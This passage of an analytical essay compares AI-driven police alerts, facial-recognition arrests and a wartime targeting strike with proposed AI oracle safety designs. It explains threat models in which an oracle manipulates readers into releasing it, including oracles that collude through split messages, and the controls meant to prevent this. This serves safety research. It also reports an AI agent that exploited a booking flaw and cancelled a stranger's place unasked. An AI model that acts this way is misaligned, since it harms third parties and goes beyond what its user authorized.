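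Charles County, also in Maryland, installed the same software in the same year but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts". When the software flags a student, Stoddard can usually send the principal a picture, ask who it is, and phone the parents if the object was a toy. He said that the district had had no false positives. He was probably referring to alerts that reached the police, because it is hard to believe that the software never flagged a harmless object. Charles County has far fewer students than Baltimore County, and a small security team might not keep up with a larger district's alerts.

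The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people get alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train staff and police twice a year. Investigators heard that principals had in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because nobody produced an attendance list. The district accepted the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators.

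Training helps only if everyone remembers it when an alert comes in. *Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, makes a better proposal, which is that the dispatch system should log cancellations automatically and dispatchers should check an alert's status before they send anyone. This would have stopped the Kenwood response even though the principal had missed the text, because every police response goes through dispatch. But the dispatcher would have needed to know that the report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" came from an alert, so the principal or the school's officer would also have had to mention that.

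### What the checks at Baltimore County's schools did stop

The same investigation contains some of the best evidence that human review prevents harm. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 alerts reached the schools, and fewer than four of those required a call to the police.

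School staff received thousands of alerts in those two years. If the district had connected the software directly to the dispatch centre, armed officers would have gone to its schools thousands of times, nearly always when there was no threat. A reporting-only system with people between the software and the police was far safer than that, even counting the one disastrous evening.

The lawsuit treats the same figure as proof that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, but the inspector general didn't find that. Some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look, so they were reasonable even if police weren't needed. But the figure casts doubt on the 90 per cent probability that the software reportedly gave for Allen's bag of chips. Unless most alerts had much lower scores, a score of 90 per cent cannot have meant that a real gun was present nine times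 out of ten.

The figures also don't count the guns that the software or its reviewers missed. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to flag the gunman's pistol before he fired. No court has ruled on this claim. Baltimore County officials shared with a county councilman examples of the system helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but the district's statement doesn't describe any of them.

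Allen and his friends are Black, and the inspector general also looked into complaints of racial bias. The office concluded that the software had shown none at Kenwood, since it considers objects and movement and ignores race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students, which an examination of the software can't answer. The Dutch experiment, in which police officers followed advice selectively, suggests the question is reasonable, but there is no evidence about what this principal would have done.

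### Fireworks on South Winchester Avenue

At Kenwood the officers arrived expecting a gun and nothing happened to confirm it. In Chicago, on 25 January 2024, something did.

Three officers in a marked car answered a ShotSpotter alert in the 8500 block of South Winchester Avenue at about 11:30 p.m., according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). In a preliminary account from COPA, Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability, the officers saw a boy standing near a house, and as one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang and the officer fired in the boy's direction. COPA later established that the bang came from fireworks and that nobody had used a gun against the officers.

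The body-camera video seems to show a slightly longer sequence. HuffPost describes officers searching the area with flashlights before the bang and running towards it afterwards. WBBM Newsradio's *Oversight agency reveals CPD officer fired weapon at boy who lit firework* places the officers in an alley and the boy in a backyard, where he can be heard trying to explain. The gunfire missed him.

COPA's statement doesn't identify the sound that set off the original alert. The obvious guess is that the boy had been letting off fireworks for a while and that ShotSpotter's software and its human reviewer both mistook one for a gunshot. In that case the review failed, and Chicago's rule that every alert was Priority 1 left the dispatcher little chance to correct the mistake. But someone may have fired a gun nearby a few minutes earlier, in which case the officer shot at a child even though the alert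 was correct and every check worked as designed.

Either way, the officers had heard a report that someone was firing a gun on that block, and a bang in the dark fitted that report. A neighbour's phone call about gunfire could have prepared them in the same way, and an officer who had heard no report might still have mistaken the bang for a shot. But the alert certainly brought three armed officers to a dark street where a boy was playing with fireworks.

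### Michael Williams and the sound of a shot

A report can also do harm months later, when prosecutors use it as evidence. In Michael Williams's case, a reviewer changed a ShotSpotter classification from firecracker to gunshot, and was the first of several people to add something to the report.

In May 2020, during a night of unrest in Chicago, Williams gave a lift to Safarian Herring, 25. Williams told police that another car pulled alongside and someone in it shot Herring. Williams drove him to hospital, where Herring died. Three months later, police charged Williams with Herring's murder. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the key evidence was a silent security video of Williams's car at a junction and a bang picked up by ShotSpotter's microphones.

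The alert contained a time, a place and a judgement that the sound was gunfire. Prosecutors combined it with the video and argued that the shot had come from inside Williams's car. ShotSpotter counts a location as correct if it is within 25 metres, and two cars side by side at a junction are about a metre apart. Even an alert that met this standard could not show whether the driver had shot his passenger or a stranger had fired through the window. Williams had said all along that someone fired a gun at about that time, and the alert was good evidence of that.

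The court process finally worked as a check. In July 2021 prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss the case, saying they had insufficient evidence. By then Williams had spent nearly a year in jail. A patrol officer who finds an empty street can discard a bad alert within minutes, but a defendant has to wait for lawyers to obtain the records, find an expert and get a court date.

### Number plates that nobody read

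Automatic plate readers photograph passing cars, turn each plate into text and compare it with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Few alerts are easier to check than theirs, because the officer about to stop the car is usually looking at the plate.

In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader mounted on a police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), it was late at night and the reader's photograph was too blurred to make out. The officers in the camera car radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a vehicle with that plate was stolen. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a dark red saloon. A sergeant further along the road spotted her car and stopped behind it at a red light, but didn't read the whole plate. Officers then ordered Green out at gunpoint,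 made her kneel and handcuffed her. They discovered the mistake when they ran the correct number.

The dispatcher's check confirmed that the number on the alert belonged to a stolen vehicle, but not that the number was on Green's car. Splitting the work between two police cars also made it easy for the officers in each to leave reading the plate to the other. A lower court had ruled for the city, but the appeals court reversed that ruling and held that a jury should decide whether the police had acted reasonably.

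A plate reader can also cause a wrongful stop when it reads the plate correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was taking four girls aged 6 to 17 to a nail salon. Officers drew their guns, made the children lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. The number on Gilliam's plate matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana, but her car had Colorado plates. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay the family $1.9 million.

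In both cases the record of the stolen vehicle contained enough to reject the match, since a car is easy to tell from a motorcycle. The officers seem to have acted on the part of the message that called for action and overlooked the part that contradicted it. Aurora's police chief said at the time that officers learn to treat a suspected stolen car as a high-risk stop, with guns drawn and everyone on the ground. As with Chicago's Priority 1 rule, the category led to an armed response, and the training applied as soon as the officers accepted that the car might be stolen.

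Both stops are fairly old, and plate readers have improved since. But police also use them much more widely now, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer wrongful stops.

### Face recognition matches marked as leads

When a detective feeds a picture of an unknown suspect into face recognition software, it returns similar faces from a database of mugshots or driving licences. Police forces that use the software usually know that it makes mistakes, and many print a warning on the results. Detroit's report on Robert Williams (no relation to Michael) carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. He was innocent, and they held him for 30 hours.

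The warning stayed in the message, unlike the cancellation at Kenwood. The detective followed it, in a sense, by looking for a second piece of evidence. He showed Williams's picture and five others to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the shop's video, which was also the source of the picture used in the search.

New York police made a similar mistake in 2025, the New York Times reported that August. A woman had complained that a delivery man exposed himself to her. Software found several possible matches for a blurry image of him, and a detective put one of them, Trevis Williams (no relation to either), in a photo line-up. The woman chose his picture. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped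 the case in July. The woman picked the wrong man even though she had seen the culprit in person, which made her a much better check on the software than Detroit's contractor.

A line-up is weak confirmation of a face recognition match because the software has already searched a huge database for somebody who looks like the culprit. An innocent person selected by the software will nearly always resemble the culprit closely, while one who is in the line-up because of a tip or a fingerprint usually will not. Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference this makes.

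| Invented example: half of all suspects are guilty | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance that a suspect the witness picks is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect found through a tip | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Suspect found through face recognition | 60% | 50% | 55% |

In the first row, the line-up raises the chance of guilt from 50 to 86 per cent. In the second, it hardly changes the chance, though the witness may be just as confident and the detective now has two pieces of evidence on file. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or an alibi, would have been a real check. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based only on a face recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

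Most of what we know about the frequency of such arrests comes from the Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025), which found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. Reporters also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules. This shows that ignoring the "lead only" warning was common among the departments that kept detailed records. We can't calculate how often a false match leads to an arrest, because nobody knows how many false matches detectives discarded. Many departments also don't tell defendants that they used the software, so eight is probably well below the true number of wrongful arrests.

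### The school in Minab

The deadliest of these cases happened in a war, and AI's role in it remains disputed. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. A strike that month hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to help identify targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive,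 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If people approved every target, Maven was a reporting-only system, and how well they reviewed the targets matters more than the fact that they approved them. The pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 people sharing the work around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target.

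The explanations in the press also involve different failures. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, officers working from paper files might have chosen it too. If warnings were ignored, somebody caught the error but couldn't stop the strike, much as at Kenwood. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias. All three explanations could be true. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so outsiders can't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they spent looking at it.

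## Oracle designs tested against the evidence

Researchers who design oracles worry mostly about a system with a motive to mislead its users. Nobody has suggested that ShotSpotter, Gun Detect or Maven had such a motive. Three of the researchers' designs are detailed enough to compare with what happened in policing: the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle and Scientist AI.

### The counterfactual oracle

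In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping its keepers' control, and could give at least one answer that would lead somebody to release it. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore give that answer.

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, because a later release would earn it nothing. But an oracle that earns nothing whatever it answers has no incentive to be accurate either. The counterfactual oracle gets round this with an occasional random event called an erasure:

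1. Someone asks about a quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, *o*.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally there is an erasure, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the true value of *F*, scores the answer against it and gives the oracle that score as its reward.

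The reward is

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which is a score that is highest on average when the forecaster reports the true expected value. One example is the squared error with a minus sign, −(*F* − *o*)². With that score, if *m* is the average value of *F* when nobody reads the answer and *v* is its variance, then

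expected reward = −(chance of erasure) × [*v* + (*m* − *o*)²].

The answer cannot change *m* or *v*, because nobody reads it when the oracle can earn a reward. The oracle therefore does best by answering *m*. An answer that tricked its readers into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because the reward is already zero whenever people read the answer.

The erasures are essential because a forecaster can sometimes reduce its error by changing the outcome, as the biased coin in *Performative Prediction* showed. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that proper scoring rules do not in general reward accuracy when forecasts affect outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as the designer likes, but no rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes.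 *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a diagram of causes and effects. In the diagram, the actual world does not affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

The argument assumes that the automatic scoring is secure. If a hidden answer could corrupt the program that scores it, the incentive to manipulate would return.

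### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and then

profit = 0.7 × (profit if nobody had read the forecast) + 0.6 × forecast.

| A company that would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast | Forecast | Profit after people read it |
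|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| Forecast that comes true | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those, but not on the forecasts that people read. Under the formula, each company's profit would be 30 per cent above a fully trained network's forecast, so forecasts between 0 and 25 would be too low by an average of 3.75.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world", since anyone reading it knows that it has been read. Asking for a forecast that comes true once announced is not a simple remedy, because more than one forecast may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced, so an oracle that picks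 one of them is also choosing her chance of success, on grounds that her question didn't supply.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company in the table, that would be 6 to 10.5. The drawback is a vaguer answer. A version of the rule that covers every self-fulfilling value would give the founder a range at least as wide as 0.1 to 0.9, which she could probably have guessed without the oracle.

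### Alerts that nobody answers

A counterfactual oracle would prevent one of the harms from predictive policing. It would keep forecasting 20 offences on the hypothetical street where recorded offences rose from 20 to 40 because each forecast brought more patrols. It would also help with coma patients, whose deaths after doctors withdraw life support seem to confirm the prediction that led to the withdrawal. But the police would need some months in which nobody saw the forecast, and the hospital would need some patients whose doctors never saw the prediction.

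This design would do less for gunshot detection. An alert goes out after the bang, so it can't affect whether a gun was fired. It can only influence the records the system later learns from. Gillooly found that officers are more likely to code an incident as high priority if the call-taker did, and an alert might affect their reports in the same way. Training on erased alerts would avoid this, but it would require leaving some alerts unanswered.

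In June 2023 New York City had 940 alerts, of which 33 were confirmed shootings that nobody had phoned in. At that rate, if the system erased 1 per cent of its alerts at random, police would miss about four such shootings a year. The system would also learn very slowly, because it would erase only about nine alerts a month and take more than four years to collect 500.

Somebody would still have to find out what caused each erased alert. Armstrong and O'Rourke require questions that the automatic process can score correctly. In their example of a medical treatment, the oracle's answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. New York police couldn't tell what had caused 82 per cent of that month's alerts, even though they went to look. A technician searching the street for shell casings a day later would probably do worse.

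Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, offers a way to avoid deliberate erasures by having them happen only inside the oracle's model of the world. The oracle uses this model to predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen, and it could learn about that from past occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question. The nearest equivalent for a city would be to run its detectors silently for a few months before launch and compare their output with 911 calls and hospital records. Nobody would lose a response they would otherwise have had, though the comparison would miss shootings that left no record.

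Even an oracle with no incentive except accuracy can mistake a bag of Doritos for a gun, and it has no control over what its readers do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different way to get honest forecasts, which is to train systems in zero-sum competition with one another. It accepts that honesty works by "putting the onus on us to use that information wisely". In the worst of the police cases, people failed to do so.

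### The low-bandwidth oracle

A counterfactual oracle may write answers of any length because it gains nothing from their effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle might gain a great deal from the effect of its answers, so they make it choose from a list of answers that could not plausibly lead to its release. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". In a looser version, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit everything shorter.

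People always read these answers, so the reward can depend on what happens next. If the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best over the next week, the reward could be

*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the chosen company's place in the final ranking. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The reward can even rest on people's opinions. To find out which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

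The short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, since naming a share may lead people to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when the oracle's answer is published. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The reward also has to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the next answer. An oracle rewarded for the results of many answers could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together.

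Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half, give the reward and shut down that oracle before they consult the other. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles would gain by supplying halves of a message that gets them released. Each half would be one of the 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked that all 1,024 combinations are safe.

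The persuasion experiments provide some support for restricting length, since AI lost its advantage over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. But it still matched a coached debater, so an effective limit would have to be far tighter.

### A short message and a large response

A gunshot alert is already a low-bandwidth message, consisting of a place, a time and a number of rounds. A hypothetical coverage area of 100 square kilometres contains 40,000 squares 50 metres on a side, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. A count of up to 16 rounds takes 4 more bits, and the second within the past minute takes 6. The total is 26 bits, roughly the information in three typed characters.

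In Chicago, police responded to those 26 bits by sending an average of 3.35 officers to search a street for about 20 minutes. The city's rule that every alert was Priority 1 determined the size of this response, so a single bit would have been enough to trigger it. Restricting a message to a few bits limits how far it can manipulate its reader, but not what the reader has already decided to do in response.

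Armstrong and O'Rourke judge the permitted list by whether an answer could free the oracle. "Gunfire at this address" is safe by that test. A police force would need a different test, based on what each permitted message would lead to.

Short messages can also make errors harder to catch. The three officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert had a picture and a video. If the system had sent them only the word "gun" and a location, they could hardly have dismissed it in two minutes. The broadcast about Tamir Rice was shorter but worse because it left out the caller's view that the gun was probably fake. A sensible list for police alerts would include ways to express doubt, as Pittsburgh does with the labels "probable" and "confirmed".

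The warning that harmless messages can become dangerous in combination also applies to policing, even without collusion. Chicago officers cited an area's history of alerts as a reason for stopping people there, on days when they weren't responding to an alert. No single alert contained any information about those people. An episodic reward couldn't have prevented this, because the officers combined the alerts themselves.

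### Scientist AI

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs try to confine a system that may already have goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system trained so that it never acquires any. They accept that an oracle still affects the world through its users, which would be dangerous if the oracle had goals. LawZero, the non-profit where Yoshua Bengio leads this work, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to lack goals as well as most of the means to act, which an ordinary reporting-only system already lacks.

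*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the design and a formal argument for its safety. The design's core is a predictor that takes a question and some context and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Ideally, this estimate would be the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a fixed set of starting assumptions with all of the training data.

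Before training, another program labels the data to separate facts from claims. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that if a company has announced that its product is safe, the program records that the company made this statement on a certain date. Whether the product is safe remains a separate question for the predictor. This is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without imitating its writers, including their goals and lies.

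In the 911 call about Tamir Rice, this labelling would have recorded both the caller's report of a pistol and the caller's belief that it was probably fake. But the labels are in the training data, and a dispatcher could still leave out the caller's doubt when speaking to officers.

### Consequence-invariant training

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the later effects of a system's answers never influence how developers reward it or which version they select. The system may still learn to forecast what people will do after reading its answers. The developer who released several coin forecasters and kept the one with the smallest live error would break this rule. Developers may include what happened after release in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

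In the formal version of the rule, developers relabel future events that the past gives no way to tell apart, such as by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. Rewarding a predictor for bringing about heads would break the rule, because the swap would change its reward. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour whether its training met this requirement, but they think developers can build the requirement into the training objective.

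When several forecasts would each come true, separate software called the scaffold chooses one using written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Choosing a forecast still means choosing what happens in the world, but people make that choice openly when they write the criteria. Heitzig offers the range as a way to make the same selection with less discretion.

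### The guardrail

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which can withhold an answer. The designers specify a harmful event, *H*, and the guardrail asks the predictor how likely *H* is if people get the answer and if they don't. It compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*):

added risk = log-odds of *H* after releasing the answer − log-odds of *H* after withholding it.

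The guardrail withholds an answer if the added risk reaches a set threshold. Suppose *H* has a 1 per cent chance of happening without the answer and a 2 per cent chance with it. The added risk is then 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

A guardrail of this kind could have helped at Kenwood. The software that flagged Taki Allen assessed only whether an object looked like a gun. A guardrail would also have estimated the chance that sending the alert would lead police to point guns at an unarmed student. The predictor's probabilities are meant to be calibrated, so if harmless objects triggered nearly all of a school's alerts, it should not assign a 90 per cent chance of a gun to a typical alert.

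The guardrail fits gunshot alerts less well because Bengio and colleagues assume that "withholding is the conservative option". They say the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is itself risky. If *H* is a police shooting, withholding an alert always looks safer, because officers can't shoot anyone while responding to an alert they never received. A guardrail with that definition might suppress true alerts along with false ones. If *H* also covers gunshot victims who die untreated, releasing an alert may reduce the risk, and the University of Chicago Crime Lab's uncertain estimate of 85 lives saved a year becomes very important. Someone has to decide how to weigh these harms before the guardrail can be useful.

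### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit that the designers set, compared with never answering at all. The result is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The predictors that training might start from can be sorted into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is a limit on how far training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most *C* × *R*. The overall share is an average across the groups, so it can't be higher than that either. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

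The proof takes a few lines, and most of the argument is about whether its conditions hold:

- *C* has to be modest. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to ensure this, because it gives training no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors.
- *R* has to be tiny. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require a predictor to make many coordinated errors, which very few would make by chance.
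- The guardrail has to keep the total risk acceptable even with a perfect predictor, since many answers that each add a little risk may add up to a lot.
- The starting assumptions and the data have to be neutral, which they would not be if somebody had chosen them to steer the result.

Nobody can compute *C* or *R* in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error would refute the claim that *R* is tiny, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

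Bengio and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. In their example, serious harm would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only meant to give a sense of scale. But it may understate the danger, because errors often have a common cause. If a tendency to misread sarcasm caused all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in a hundred had that tendency, the share would be one in a hundred.

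The theorem also leaves out the harms most visible in policing. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people and honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states these limits plainly and adds that the argument is not an absolute guarantee. In Taylor's simulator, one false sentence about a gun was enough to more than double mistaken shootings, without any coordination.

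These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about hidden goals, and ruling out such goals would be very valuable. But there is no working system to test yet. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that labels the data, but not a finished method. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### Comparing the designs

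| Harm | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system chooses answers for their effect on people | Removes the incentive | Limits the effect | Aims to remove the incentive |
| Forecasts create the records that confirm them | Prevents this if some forecasts go unread | No help | Helps if the records show what each forecast led people to do |
| An honest mistake produces a false alert | No help | No help | Helps only if the guardrail withholds the alert |
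| Doubts disappear on the way to the officers | No help | May make it worse | No help after release |
| Answering alerts delays help for other callers | No help | No help | Helps only if the guardrail withholds alerts |
| Someone misuses a correct answer | No help | Blocks long answers only | Helps only if the guardrail withholds the answer |

Any guardrail that assessed alerts one at a time would have difficulty preventing delays. In Chicago, each extra alert was associated with only a few more seconds' wait for other urgent calls, but these added up over a day. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers. A police force could do something similar without any AI by lowering the priority of unsupported alerts whenever few cars are free.

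A length limit prevents only some misuse. Instructions for making a virus are too long to fit into a few bits, but a home address is short and is all a stalker needs. A counterfactual oracle would give a stalker the same accurate answer as anyone else, since its reward doesn't depend on who is asking. Misuse was Karnofsky's main worry about tools. Of these designs, only Scientist AI has a part that could refuse a harmful request, though its safety theorem doesn't cover misuse.

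### How far police alerts resemble an oracle

The police evidence can't show whether a powerful oracle would deceive its users, because a gunshot detector has no goals and can't argue with a dispatcher who doubts it. The false alerts and delays happened without any attempt to mislead, so such harms could remain even if Scientist AI worked perfectly. An oracle with goals and the persuasive skill of recent chatbots could also cause harms that no study of policing would reveal.

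In other ways, policing is an unusually harsh test. Officers carry guns, have seconds to decide, and can't ask a gunshot detection system follow-up questions. A chemist who consults an oracle can rephrase the question, ask a colleague and run an experiment before acting. The chemist also chose to ask, whereas officers receive alerts they didn't request. The chemist can often leave an answer unused for a week without harm, but a gunshot alert may concern someone who is bleeding, so even an hour's delay may be harmful.

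But time helps only if people can use it to check the answer. Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment faced no emergency, yet wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced. Prosecutors had months to consider what a ShotSpotter alert could prove about Michael Williams, and he still spent nearly a year in jail. Checking also becomes harder as the oracle improves, because its most valuable answers are those nobody could have worked out without it.

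An oracle's mistakes could also spread much further. A false gunshot alert affects one street, but if thousands of hospitals consulted the same oracle, the same mistake could affect patients in all of them before anyone compared results. But a widely used system also gives researchers many more cases to find a mistake in, if somebody records the outcomes.

### Harm from an agent that acted

The reporting restriction prevents some harm outright. Lu and Bengio recount a 2026 case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked his personal AI agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check whether a user was entitled to cancel somebody else's place. It tested this weakness by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He had not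 told it to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the lost place.

A chatbot with no access to the booking system could not have done this. At most it could have told him that such a weakness might exist. He objected as soon as he learned what the agent had done, so he would very probably have rejected the idea if he had heard it beforehand. His review would have worked as a check because the proposal was easy to understand, he was in no hurry, and he could see that it was unfair to someone else.

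The agent also couldn't test its idea harmlessly, because testing it meant carrying out the cancellation. An adviser would have had to leave the idea untested or ask the man to try it. The stranger would have kept the place, but the adviser would have been less useful, as Gwern predicts in his argument for agents.

This is one case, and the stranger lost only a place on a waiting list for a gym class. An agent that did the same on a waiting list for surgery could cause serious harm in the time it takes to send a request. If the system had been limited to giving advice, it could not have cancelled the stranger's place itself, but a less scrupulous user could have followed the same advice and cancelled it.
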